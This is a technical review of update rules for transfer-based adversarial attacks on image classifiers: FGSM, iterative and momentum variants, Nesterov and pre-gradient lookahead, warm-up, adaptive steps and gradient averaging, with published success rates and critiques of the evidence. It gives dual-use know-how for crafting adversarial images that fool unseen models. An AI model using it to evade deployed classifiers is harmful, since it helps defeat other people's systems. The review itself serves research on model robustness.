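# Momentum, Nesterov, variance-tuning and flatness-seeking update rules for transferable adversarial examples

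## Transfer attacks and how they are measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine learning model get it wrong. In image classification, the alteration is usually a faint pattern spread over all the pixels, and the picture looks the same to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found that many of them also fool models that were not used to make them. In one test on handwritten digits, they built adversarial examples on a small neural network and tried them on another network with layers half as wide. The second network got 20.3% of them wrong, while larger random noise caused no errors. Examples also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data.

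In a transfer attack, the attacker uses one model, the surrogate, to compute the perturbation, then gives the finished image to a victim model whose architecture and parameters the attacker cannot see. In principle, then, keeping a classifier private is not enough to protect it. However, *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) points out that published tests nearly always assume the attacker has the victim's training data, or a surrogate trained on the same dataset, which helps the attacker considerably. The success rates below are therefore weak evidence about victims trained on different data.

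To improve transfer, an attacker can train a different surrogate, change the loss, or randomly resize and shift the image before each gradient computation. An attacker can also change only the update rule, which turns gradients into the next version of the image. Momentum, Nesterov lookahead, variance tuning and the search for flat maxima all change the update rule. They are easy to swap in because they need only the surrogate's gradients.

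### One step or many

Write x for the original image, y for its correct label and J(x′, y) for the surrogate's loss on an altered image x′. The loss is normally the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so a high loss means a badly wrong model. The attack is then an optimisation problem:

maximise J(x′, y), subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

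The perturbation limit ε caps the change to each pixel value but not the number of values that change. The attack is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack is harder because it has to produce one particular wrong label. J is the surrogate's loss, since the attacker cannot compute the victim's. The attack's success therefore depends on how reliably raising J also raises the victim's loss.

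The oldest gradient-based solution comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They treated the loss as if it were linear around x. For a linear function the best move under a per-pixel cap is obvious: push every pixel value by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. That gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

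x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Computing this perturbation takes one gradient calculation. The same linear approximation explains why such small changes do so much damage. If a linear unit has n inputs and weights of average size m, the perturbation shifts its output by εmn. The shift therefore grows with n even though the cap ε stays fixed, and a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has about 268,000 values.

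Real networks are only roughly linear, so the gradient at x is a poor guide far from x. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient at each one. Their version moved every pixel value by 1 per step, for 20 steps when ε was 16, and clipped the result whenever it left the permitted range. Later papers mostly fix the number of steps T and set the step size to ε/T. This is the iterative method, I-FGSM:

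x₀ = x, and xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (ε/T) · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) for t = 0, …, T − 1

With T = 1 it is FGSM again. With this step size the image cannot leave the permitted range however the steps fall.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same kind of iteration as I-FGSM, but it starts from a uniformly random point inside the ε range instead of the clean image, and projects back into the range after each step. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 starting points for each of several small test images. The runs ended at many different maxima, in nearly perpendicular directions from one another, but the loss at these maxima was almost the same. Which maximum the search finds therefore hardly matters for attacking the surrogate itself, but it may matter a great deal for transfer, because maxima with equal loss on the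 surrogate may not do equal harm to another model. The random start itself does not seem to help, as Li and colleagues found that PGD transferred slightly worse than I-FGSM in most of their comparisons.

All of these methods apply the sign function to the gradient, which keeps the direction of each pixel's effect on the loss but discards its strength. A pixel that barely affects the loss therefore moves as far as one that affects it strongly. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-dimensional example in which a gradient of (0.5, 0.1) becomes (1, 1), which points 33.7 degrees away from it. In D dimensions, the cosine of this angle is the sum of the absolute gradient values divided by √D times the gradient's Euclidean length. It reaches 1 only when all the entries have equal magnitude. If the entries followed a normal distribution, the angle would be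 about 37 degrees, so the two-dimensional example is not unusual.

Attacks use the sign despite this loss of direction because, under a per-pixel cap, it moves every pixel value by the full amount allowed at each step, whereas raw gradient values are tiny and uneven. Cheng and colleagues replaced the sign with a rescaled gradient and reported an average gain of 9.5% on untargeted transfer attacks, so losing the direction does weaken transfer. Most later work has nonetheless taken the sign function for granted, according to *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2023). As long as the sign stays, a new update rule can alter a given step only by changing which pixel values go up and which go down.

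### The overfitting puzzle

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) reported in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* that I-FGSM does not make the better attack, even though it is the better optimiser. They took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled images, and built adversarial versions on Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google. They then counted how often each model misclassified them.

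| Model shown the images | FGSM | I-FGSM, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (the surrogate) | 72.3% | 100.0% |
| Inception-v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% |

Dong and colleagues varied the number of I-FGSM steps from one to ten and found that success against unseen models fell gradually as the steps increased. With ten steps, the attack fooled the surrogate every time but did worse on every other model than with one step.

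They explain this by comparing the construction of an adversarial example to training a model. The image corresponds to the parameters, the surrogate to the training data, and transfer to performance on new data. In this analogy, a single step "underfits" because it relies on a linear approximation over a distance where the approximation no longer holds, so it often fails even on the surrogate. Taking many greedy steps "overfits" because it leads to the nearest local maximum, which may be high only because of a quirk in the surrogate's decision boundary that no other network shares. Dong and colleagues added momentum to I-FGSM to address both problems.

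The pattern itself is solid, though not universal. Across the twelve pairs of ordinarily trained models in the same experiment, FGSM transferred better in ten, and the two exceptions both had Inception-v3 as the victim. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, found the same pattern with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. I-FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images, against 49.2% for FGSM, but on the older VGG-16 I-FGSM dropped to 36.5% and FGSM reached 54.6%. FGSM did better on all twelve of the other models and defences they tried, sometimes by less than a point. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) describes the same reversal for malware detectors, where FGSM transferred better than PGD to a random forest.

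Another possible explanation is that FGSM makes bigger changes, moving essentially every pixel value by the full 16. Under I-FGSM, a pixel value that goes up on seven steps and down on three ends only 6.4 from where it began. Both attacks have the same cap, but I-FGSM's total perturbation is smaller, and Dong and colleagues suggest that a larger total perturbation may help transfer.

Size cannot be the full explanation, however. In the same paper, when the surrogate combined three networks instead of one, I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM, even though FGSM still made larger changes. On Inception-v3, which was left out of the combination, I-FGSM succeeded on 72.1% of images and FGSM on 45.7%. I-FGSM also did better when each of the other three networks was left out in turn. This is roughly what one should expect if the problem is overfitting, since adding networks is like adding training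 data, which makes overfitting harder. The evidence is indirect, but it seems stronger than the original comparison.

The gap between one-step and iterative methods also depends on how success is counted. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had reported the gap a year earlier and suggested, without testing it, that iterative methods overfit to the parameters of a specific network. Among images that had already fooled the surrogate, their success rates from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 were 47% for the one-step method and 33% for the iterative one. When they counted every image, the rates were 45% and 42%. The gap was wider again, at 22% against 13%, when an error meant that the correct label was not among the model's five best guesses.

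### The usual test and its scores

Most papers on update rules use a version of Dong and colleagues' set-up: about 1,000 ImageNet-type images, an untargeted attack, ε = 16 on the 0 to 255 scale and T = 10 steps of 1.6 each. The limit of 16 comes from the physical-world experiments of Kurakin and colleagues, who judged that people notice perturbations of that size only as slight noise, if at all.

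The main score is the transfer rate, which is the share of adversarial images that the victim misclassifies. Wang and colleagues call it the attack success rate and compute it over all the adversarial images. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a "fooling rate", computed only over images that already fool the surrogate, as in the first pair of Kurakin figures above. This favors attacks that often fail on the surrogate. FGSM fooled Inception-v4 on 28.2% of Dong's images, but it fooled the surrogate on only 72.3%, so its fooling rate could be as high as 39%. I-FGSM fooled the surrogate every time, so both measures are 22.8%.

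A victim model also misclassifies some clean images, and these errors inflate its apparent transfer rate. Dong and colleagues avoided this by choosing clean images that all their models classified correctly.

The benchmark of Li and colleagues reports the victim's accuracy on the adversarial images rather than the transfer rate, so a lower number means a stronger attack. They chose accuracy because it lets other people add new victim models later without re-selecting the images. Every victim in the original benchmark classifies all 5,000 clean images correctly, so the transfer rate is 100% minus the accuracy. For example, images generated with I-FGSM on a ResNet-50 left the victims with an average accuracy of 87.79%, which is a transfer rate of 12.21%.

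That figure still isn't directly comparable with those from Dong and colleagues. Li and colleagues set ε to 8 and took 100 steps of size 1, so an image can reach the edge of its permitted range after eight steps and then move along it for the rest of the run. They also applied the victim model's normal resizing and cropping to each image, which many earlier papers had skipped. Without this preprocessing, the average accuracy was 86.16%, which made the attack look slightly stronger than it was.

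### Steps and gradients

The number of steps is a poor measure of how much computation an attack uses, because nearly all of it goes into gradients and a method can compute more than one per step. FGSM uses one gradient per image and ten-step I-FGSM uses ten. The variance-tuning attack in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (Wang and He, 2021) also takes ten steps, but at each one it computes the gradient at the current image and at 20 random points nearby. That makes 21 gradients per step and 210 per image. In a results table, it appears next to ten-gradient methods under the same heading, T = 10.

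A comparison at matched budget gives every method the same total number of gradients, the same ε and the same input augmentation. A method that normally computes fewer gradients also needs a sensible way to use the extra ones, such as averaging several at each step. If I-FGSM's transfer rate keeps falling past ten steps, as it did up to ten, running it for 210 steps would make it a weaker baseline.

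## The case for momentum and lookahead

Dong and colleagues attribute I-FGSM's poor transfer to greedy steps that end in loss maxima specific to the surrogate. Networks trained on the same task learn similar decision boundaries around an image, which is why adversarial examples transfer at all. But the boundaries differ in detail, and each network has small regions near the image that it alone misclassifies. A greedy search that reaches a maximum in one of these regions stays there, because every small move lowers the loss.

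On this view, the attacker needs a better optimiser, meaning one that passes over maxima specific to the surrogate and settles on maxima that other networks share. There is almost nothing left to gain on the surrogate itself, since I-FGSM already fooled Inception-v3 on 100% of the images. People who train neural networks have a similar problem with poor local optima, and one of their oldest remedies is momentum, which Boris Polyak published in 1964. The optimiser keeps a running total of past gradients and steps along that total instead of the latest gradient.

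### MI-FGSM line by line

Dong and colleagues' attack, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method or MI-FGSM, starts with x₀ = x and an empty total, g₀ = 0. It then repeats two lines T times:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (ε/T) · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The first line shrinks the old total or leaves it unchanged, depending on the decay factor μ, and adds the new gradient. The second line is the I-FGSM step with the total in place of the gradient. Each iteration computes one gradient, so MI-FGSM takes the same amount of computation as I-FGSM.

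The symbol ‖·‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a gradient's entries. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm gives every gradient the same total weight in the sum. Dong and colleagues did this because the scale of the gradient varies from step to step. When the surrogate is almost certain of the correct label, the cross-entropy loss is nearly flat and the gradient is tiny. Once the image begins to fool the surrogate, the gradient is much larger. Without the division, a few late gradients would outweigh the early ones. I-FGSM doesn't have this problem because it takes the sign of each gradient separately. Dong and colleagues add that any other measure of length would work as well as the L1 norm, which is true for MI-FGSM, but the choice matters for Nesterov lookahead.

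With μ = 0, the method discards the old total at each step and is identical to I-FGSM. With μ = 1, the total is the unweighted sum of all the normalised gradients so far.

An image with two pixel values is enough to show the difference. Suppose the normalised gradients at three successive steps are (0.6, 0.4), (0.7, −0.3) and (0.6, 0.4) for both methods. In a real attack, the two methods would reach different points and so have different gradients.

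| Step | Normalised gradient | I-FGSM moves | Total with μ = 1 | MI-FGSM moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | up, up | (0.6, 0.4) | up, up |
| 2 | (0.7, −0.3) | up, down | (1.3, 0.1) | up, up |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.4) | up, up | (1.9, 0.5) | up, up |

The first pixel moves the same way under both attacks. The second moves up, down and up under I-FGSM, ending one step above where it began. Under MI-FGSM the single negative gradient is too small to make the total negative, so the pixel ends three steps up. The decay factor μ sets how much opposing gradient it takes to reverse a pixel's direction. With μ = 0.5, the second pixel's total at step 2 would be 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and MI-FGSM would move it down as I-FGSM does. Any μ above 0.75 keeps it moving up.

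Values of μ above 1 give old gradients more weight than new ones. At μ = 2, the first gradient counts 512 times as much as the tenth, slightly more than the other nine together. If a pixel's gradient stays about the same size, the first step therefore fixes its direction, and ten small steps in that direction add up to FGSM. So raising μ from 0 to 2 takes the attack most of the way from I-FGSM to FGSM. Dong and colleagues tried this range in steps of 0.1 and found that success against unseen models rose to a peak at around μ = 1 and then fell. Most later papers have kept μ = 1.

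### What momentum gained

In the experiment described earlier, Dong and colleagues also included three victims hardened by ensemble adversarial training, which mixes adversarial examples built on other networks into the training data. These are the transfer rates from Inception-v3:

| Victim | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 19.9% | 48.0% |
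| ResNet-152 | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Hardened Inception-v3, first version | 7.5% | 15.1% |
| Hardened Inception-v3, second version | 6.4% | 15.2% |
| Hardened Inception-ResNet-v2 | 4.1% | 7.8% |

Momentum roughly doubled the transfer rate without computing more gradients. It beat I-FGSM and FGSM on all twelve pairs of ordinarily trained networks. For attacks crafted on Inception-ResNet-v2 and tested on Inception-v4, the rate rose from 20.8% with I-FGSM to 62.1% with momentum. Rates against the hardened target models also doubled, but they started so low that most attacks still failed.

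To fool the hardened networks more often, Dong and colleagues attacked six networks at once and kept the seventh as the victim. With 20 steps, MI-FGSM fooled the three hardened networks on 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3% of images, compared with 18.6%, 18.7% and 9.9% for I-FGSM. For each hardened victim, the six attacked networks included the other two hardened ones, which presumably helped a good deal.

Their team also entered the attack in a contest at the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference (now NeurIPS) and won both the untargeted and the targeted competition. The organisers supplied 5,000 images, set perturbation limits between 4 and 16, and ran every attack against every defence that other teams had submitted. This is good evidence that most papers on transfer lack, because the attackers did not choose the victims. But the untargeted entry attacked eight networks together, including four trained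 on adversarial examples, so the results don't show how much momentum contributed apart from the ensemble.

The results fit the greedy-step explanation. As the number of steps rose from one to ten, I-FGSM's success on unseen models fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high, so taking many steps is not harmful in itself. Dong and colleagues also measured the angle between successive updates and found that MI-FGSM's updates pointed in more similar directions than I-FGSM's. They took this as a sign that momentum stabilizes the search and carries it past local maxima specific to the surrogate.

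The angle measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because successive totals share most of their terms. If ten gradients of equal length are all at right angles to one another, the sum of the first nine and the sum of all ten still have a cosine similarity of √(9/10), or about 0.95. Taking signs would lower this to about 0.8 if the entries were normally distributed, which is still very high. The formula therefore almost guarantees a steadier direction, even if the surrogate's gradients have nothing in common worth averaging.

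### Does momentum win by moving further?

The two-pixel example suggests that momentum may instead help simply by making the total perturbation larger under the same ε. Dong and colleagues also mention this explanation.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization*, found that the cosine similarity between the raw gradients of different steps was close to zero. To estimate how much momentum enlarges the perturbation, we can therefore assume that the ten normalised gradients at a pixel are independent, similar in scale and equally likely to point up or down. Under I-FGSM, the pixel value then follows a random walk with steps of 1.6 and ends on average 3.9 from its original value. Under MI-FGSM with μ = 1, each step follows the sign of the gradients' running total, which seldom changes, so the average net change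 is 10.7. On these assumptions, momentum makes the perturbation more than two and a half times as large without extracting any useful information from the gradients.

The figure for momentum closely matches measurements. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack*, by Zhu, Ren and colleagues, reports the average change per pixel over 1,000 images for five attacks, including MI-FGSM and its Nesterov version, with ε = 16 and ten steps. All five averages were between 10 and 11. The paper also reports that more than half of the perturbation's signs were still changing at the end of the run. Signs can't have changed that often throughout the run, because a net change of 10.5 equals 6.6 of the ten steps, which allows at most three or four reversals per pixel.

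I-FGSM was not among the five attacks, and 3.9 is only an estimate for it. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect support. It scored attacks by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the altered images as a group have drifted from the clean ones. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate and ε = 8, I-FGSM scored 11.7 and MI-FGSM 30.3. FID does not measure pixel changes directly, but a gap this wide is hard to explain if the two perturbations are about the same size.

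Larger perturbations do seem to transfer better. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) found a strong positive correlation, among I-FGSM attacks, between the transfer rate and the L2 norm (Euclidean length) of the perturbation. It also reports that I-FGSM transfers better than FGSM if it runs for enough iterations, and attributes I-FGSM's apparent overfitting to too few steps rather than too many. That contradicts the decline Dong and colleagues saw between one step and ten, or at least suggests that the decline does not continue. *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (2021) proposes in its title to judge attacks under a per-pixel cap by the Euclidean length of their perturbations.

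However, perturbation size alone cannot explain transfer success. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full 16, about 1.5 times MI-FGSM's average change, but its success rate on Inception-v4 was only 28.2%, compared with 48.8% for MI-FGSM. In the decay-factor experiment, raising μ above 1 should have made the perturbation even larger, because pixels reverse less often, yet the success rate fell.

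Dong and colleagues also tried attacks that limit the perturbation's Euclidean length instead of the change to each pixel. Under this limit, the one-step attack uses the entire allowance, but an iterative attack does so only if all its steps point the same way. With three or more networks as surrogates and Inception-v3 as the victim, the one-step version succeeded on 52.7% of images, the plain iterative version on 65.3% and the momentum version on 89.7%. As before, the most successful attack made a smaller perturbation than the one-step attack.

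None of this quite rules out the rival explanation that momentum helps by making the perturbation larger. I-FGSM may have good directions but a small perturbation, and FGSM a large perturbation but a poor direction. Momentum could then win by getting most of FGSM's size with directions nearly as good as I-FGSM's, without being any better at avoiding maxima specific to the surrogate. Testing this would require comparing I-FGSM and MI-FGSM at the same average change instead of the same ε. Size probably accounts for a fair part of momentum's gain over I-FGSM, but it is a much poorer explanation for differences among the momentum methods, whose perturbations are all about the same size.

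### Nesterov lookahead

In ordinary optimisation, Nesterov's accelerated gradient is a small change to momentum that often speeds it up. The accumulated total is about to carry the search forward whatever the next gradient turns out to be. It therefore makes sense to compute that gradient further along, near where the search is heading, so that it can correct the total before the search overshoots. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, built this into MI-FGSM and called the result NI-FGSM. It adds one line at the start of each step:

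x̃ₜ = xₜ + α · μ · gₜ

where α is the step size. The attack computes the gradient at x̃ₜ instead of xₜ, and then updates the total and the image exactly as MI-FGSM does. The actual step still starts from xₜ, and there is still one gradient per step.

Using adversarial examples crafted on Inception-v3, NI-FGSM achieved success rates of 52.6% on Inception-v4, 51.4% on Inception-ResNet-v2 and 41.0% on ResNet-101. Lin and colleagues also compared it with MI-FGSM at 4 to 16 iterations, and NI-FGSM did better on both unseen victim models at the same number of iterations. They argue that lookahead helps the search escape poor maxima sooner.

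*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) provides a cleaner set of numbers, comparing the whole family side by side with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The last row is the paper's own variant of lookahead, PI-FGSM.

| Attack | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-101 | Hardened Inception-v3 (two versions) | Hardened Inception-ResNet-v2 |
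|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 20.3% | 18.5% | 16.1% | 4.6%, 5.2% | 2.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 44.5% | 42.0% | 36.3% | 13.4%, 13.7% | 6.5% |
| NI-FGSM | 51.9% | 50.4% | 41.0% | 13.4%, 13.2% | 5.7% |
| PI-FGSM | 60.2% | 59.1% | 49.0% | 14.9%, 14.6% | 6.5% |

Lookahead added between 5 and 8 points on the ordinary victims and nothing on the hardened ones. The gain on ordinary victims comes from the direction of the perturbation rather than its size. *Adversarial Example Soups* (2024) reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of the mean squared pixel change, of 26.95 for MI-FGSM and 26.92 for NI-FGSM, both equivalent to a typical change of about 11.5 grey levels. The advantage also depends on the set-up. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate and ε = 8, Tao and colleagues found a gap of only 1.3 points on Inception-v3, with 38.1% for NI-FGSM and 36.8% for MI-FGSM.

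### How far ahead does it look?

The published formula has a problem of scale. In these experiments an image is 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values. After the first step the total g₁ is a single gradient divided by its L1 norm, so its absolute values add up to 1 and average 1/268,203. With α = 1.6 and μ = 1, the first lookahead therefore displaces the average pixel value by

1.6 / 268,203 ≈ 0.000006 grey levels

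The lookahead is zero at the first step, since g₀ = 0. Even at the tenth step, with nine gradients accumulated, the average displacement cannot exceed 0.00005. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 0.000006 to a pixel value above 128 leaves it unchanged. An attack that followed the formula literally would compute its gradients at practically the same points as MI-FGSM and should get practically the same transfer rates.

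MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM differed by more than 8 points on Inception-ResNet-v2, so the experiments probably used a normaliser other than the L1 norm. The obvious candidate is the mean absolute value, which is the L1 norm divided by the number of entries. This would make every g 268,203 times larger, and the first nonzero lookahead of NI-FGSM would then move pixel values by 1.6 on average, exactly one step. MI-FGSM would not be affected, because the sign function discards a common factor, and this may be why the discrepancy attracts so little notice.

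*Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable* (Zou, Duan and colleagues, 2020) provides some independent evidence for this. It plots the accumulated gradients of a momentum attack at each of its ten steps, and by the later steps the values tended to lie above 1 or below −1. Under the L1 formula, the absolute values in the accumulated gradient can sum to at most ten after ten steps, so at most ten of its 268,203 entries could be that large. Division by the mean absolute value fits the plots much better. This evidence comes from one related implementation, but anyone reproducing NI-FGSM should check the normaliser in the code rather than rely on the equation.

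If the mean absolute value is right, "lookahead" is a slightly misleading name. The next step moves every pixel value by exactly 1.6, whereas the lookahead adds the accumulated gradient without taking its sign, so pixels with large accumulated gradients move far and others hardly move. The average lookahead distance also grows as gradients accumulate. If the gradients are nearly unrelated, as the cosine measurements suggest, it would reach about 4.8 by the tenth step, three times the size of the actual step. NI-FGSM would then compute its gradient well beyond the image's next position, and that distance may help as much as the anticipation does.

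### Looking along the last gradient

The 2021 paper by Wang and colleagues questions the direction of the lookahead. Their PI-FGSM, for "pre-gradient guided", replaces the accumulated total in the lookahead with the gradient from the previous step alone:

x̃ₜ = xₜ + α · g̃ₜ₋₁

where g̃ₜ₋₁ is that previous gradient. The total still determines the step. In the table above, this change gained another 8 to 9 points over NI-FGSM on the ordinary victims and about 1 point on the hardened ones. With four networks as surrogates the effect on hardened victims was much larger: 52.5%, 45.3% and 29.6%, against 41.2%, 34.9% and 22.9% for NI-FGSM.

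Their explanation is that the accumulated gradient contains too much history to describe the loss near the current image, so it points the lookahead in the wrong direction. That may be right, but the experiment changes the lookahead's distance as well as its direction. NI-FGSM's lookahead gets longer as gradients accumulate, unlike PI-FGSM's. The printed formula also leaves the previous gradient unnormalised, so the length of PI-FGSM's lookahead depends on how steep the surrogate's loss is. Comparing the two directions at the same distance would be more informative.

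"PI-FGSM" is also the usual name for the patch-wise attack of Gao and colleagues (2020), which is unrelated to lookahead. That attack enlarges the step size and redistributes the part of the perturbation that clipping would remove. The PI-FGSM in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues is probably the patch-wise attack. It scored 38.3% on one of the defences, where NI-FGSM scored 12.7%, a far bigger gap than the pre-gradient method has shown against any hardened victim from a single surrogate.

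### Starting with momentum already built up

Momentum takes a few steps to accumulate, so the early steps of MI-FGSM are nearly as greedy as those of I-FGSM. Wang and colleagues (2022) treat this as a defect, which they call "gradient elimination". Their remedy, global momentum initialisation (GI-FGSM), runs MI-FGSM for five warm-up steps, then restarts from the clean image for the usual ten steps, keeping only the accumulated total as g₀.

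The five warm-up steps are ten times the normal size, to collect gradients from a wider region than small steps could reach. The paper's algorithm uses a normal step of ε/T, which makes a warm-up step 16, so the first one is FGSM and the next four jump between distant corners of the permitted range. (The list of experimental settings gives a normal step of 1, which would make the warm-up step 10.) With μ = 1, the warm-up gradients keep their full weight, so they still make up a third of the total at the last step.

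With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and Inception-v4 as the victim, the warm-up raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 44.4% to 54.1% and NI-FGSM's from 52.1% to 58.7%. The largest gains came with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the victim, where both attacks improved by more than 15 points. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, success rates against hardened victims barely changed. One fell from 14.5% to 14.3%, and the other two rose by about a point or less. The gains against hardened victims were larger when Wang and colleagues combined the attack with three kinds of input augmentation, with MI-FGSM rising from 64.1% to 74.9% on the first of these victims.

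GI-FGSM computes 15 gradients per image, against ten for the attacks it improves on, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) found that the warm-up helped only a few attacks and did not improve NI-FGSM or PI-FGSM. The paper's alternative uses the same five extra gradients but takes them at random points around the clean image, without a warm-up path. This improved all five attacks tested, and by more than GI-FGSM did. If that result holds up, the warm-up probably helps more through its wide sampling than by giving momentum a head start.

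### Adaptive step sizes

In all the attacks described so far, every pixel value moves by the same amount at each step, even when the evidence for its direction is weak. In the two-pixel example, the second pixel moved a full step although its total was only 0.1. Training algorithms such as Adam avoid this by scaling each parameter's step individually, and several attacks use the same idea.

Zou and colleagues call theirs AI-FGTM. It keeps two running sums for each pixel value, m for the gradients and v for their squares, and moves the pixel by

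αₜ · tanh(λ · m / (√v + δ))

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The ratio is large when past gradients agree and small when they cancel. The tanh function is close to a straight line near zero and levels off at ±1, so confident pixels take nearly a full step and doubtful ones a fraction of it. The full step αₜ also grows during the attack. With the recommended settings it goes from about 0.9 to 1.9, and the ten steps still add up to ε.

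Zou and colleagues tested the parts separately, in an attack that already used momentum and input augmentation, against six defended victims.

| Version | Mean success | Mean pixel change |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum and sign | 82.0% | 10.46 |
| With tanh in place of sign | 82.4% | 9.14 |
| With Adam-style scaling | 83.6% | 9.20 |
| With both | 83.1% | 7.86 |
| Also with less blurring of the gradient | 86.5% | 7.82 |
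| Also with growing steps | 88.0% | 8.11 |

Tanh and Adam-style scaling together made the perturbation a quarter smaller without reducing success, which is the best evidence here against perturbation size as the main cause of transfer. Most of the reduction presumably came from pixels whose gradients kept changing sign, and moving those pixels by full steps seems to have achieved very little. The table gives weaker support for adaptive rules. The two adaptive components together gained about one point, and the largest single improvement came from blurring the gradient less, which is a change to the augmentation.

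A more recent method, AdaMI, comes from the 2025 paper by Tao and colleagues. They point out that the sign function is itself a kind of scaling, because sign(g) equals g divided by the square root of g². AdaMI replaces g² with a moving average v of the squared momentum:

vₜ₊₁ = β · vₜ + (1 − β) · gₜ₊₁², and each pixel moves by αₜ · gₜ₊₁ / √(vₜ₊₁ + δ)

With β = 0, this is MI-FGSM, apart from the tiny δ. With β = 0.5, the second pixel's totals of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 give moves of 1.41α, 0.47α and 1.30α, so the doubtful second step is about a third of the first. MI-FGSM would move the pixel by α each time.

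Tao and colleagues prove that AdaMI converges to the maximum loss, and note that MI-FGSM has no such guarantee. Their proof assumes that the surrogate's loss is concave over the permitted range, which rules out separate local maxima. This is hard to accept for an attack meant to avoid bad local maxima, and the PGD runs of Mądry and colleagues ended at many different maxima. The guarantee also applies to the average of the images along the path, whereas the attack returns the last one. Even perfect convergence on the surrogate would not imply better transfer, as I-FGSM shows.

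The measured gains are small but fairly consistent. For examples crafted on ResNet-34 with ε = 8, AdaMI raised MI-FGSM's transfer rate from 36.8% to 38.4% on Inception-v3 and from 45.8% to 49.2% on MobileNet-v2. The same change to NI-FGSM gained 1.5 percentage points on Inception-v3. AdaMI needs no extra gradients, but FID rose from 30.3 to 34.6, so unlike AI-FGTM's, its improvement came with a somewhat more visible perturbation.

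## The case for averaging gradients around the image

Momentum and lookahead combine gradients from successive steps, but each step still depends on the gradient at a single point. A second account attributes poor transfer to this single-point gradient, treating it as the sum of a direction that other networks share and noise specific to the surrogate. If the noise changes quickly from point to point and the shared direction changes slowly, averaging the gradient over many nearby points will cancel most of the noise and keep the shared direction.

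The near-zero cosine similarity between the raw gradients of different steps suggests such noise. Each step moves a pixel value by only 1.6 grey levels, so a gradient that described the loss over any useful distance should not change direction so completely.

*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) turned the idea into a simple attack. It is I-FGSM with one change, which replaces the gradient with the mean of m gradients at points with added Gaussian noise ξᵢ:

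G = (1/m) · Σ ∇J(xₜ + ξᵢ), and xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(G)

Averaging gradients around the image amounts to climbing a smoothed loss, whose value at each image is the average loss over nearby images. The paper argues that an adversarial image that still fools one network after random noise is added should also fool other networks. The search for flat maxima starts from a similar intuition.

### A one-dimensional example

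Suppose the loss depends on a single number x:

J(x) = x + 0.5 sin(20x)

The loss rises steadily except for a ripple that never adds or subtracts more than 0.5, so an attacker seeking a high loss should always increase x. But the gradient is 1 + 10 cos(20x), which swings between −9 and 11 and is negative at 47% of all points, where a sign-based step goes the wrong way. The ripple dominates the gradient because it is steep, even though it is low.

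Now average the gradient over the interval from x − 0.3 to x + 0.3. In one dimension, the mean gradient over an interval is the rise in loss from one end to the other, divided by the width:

[J(x + 0.3) − J(x − 0.3)] / 0.6 = 1 + 10 · (sin 6 / 6) · cos(20x) ≈ 1 − 0.47 cos(20x)

The averaged gradient stays between 0.53 and 1.47, so it has the correct sign everywhere. The interval has to be wide enough, because averaging over x ± 0.05 gives 1 + 8.4 cos(20x), which still changes sign.

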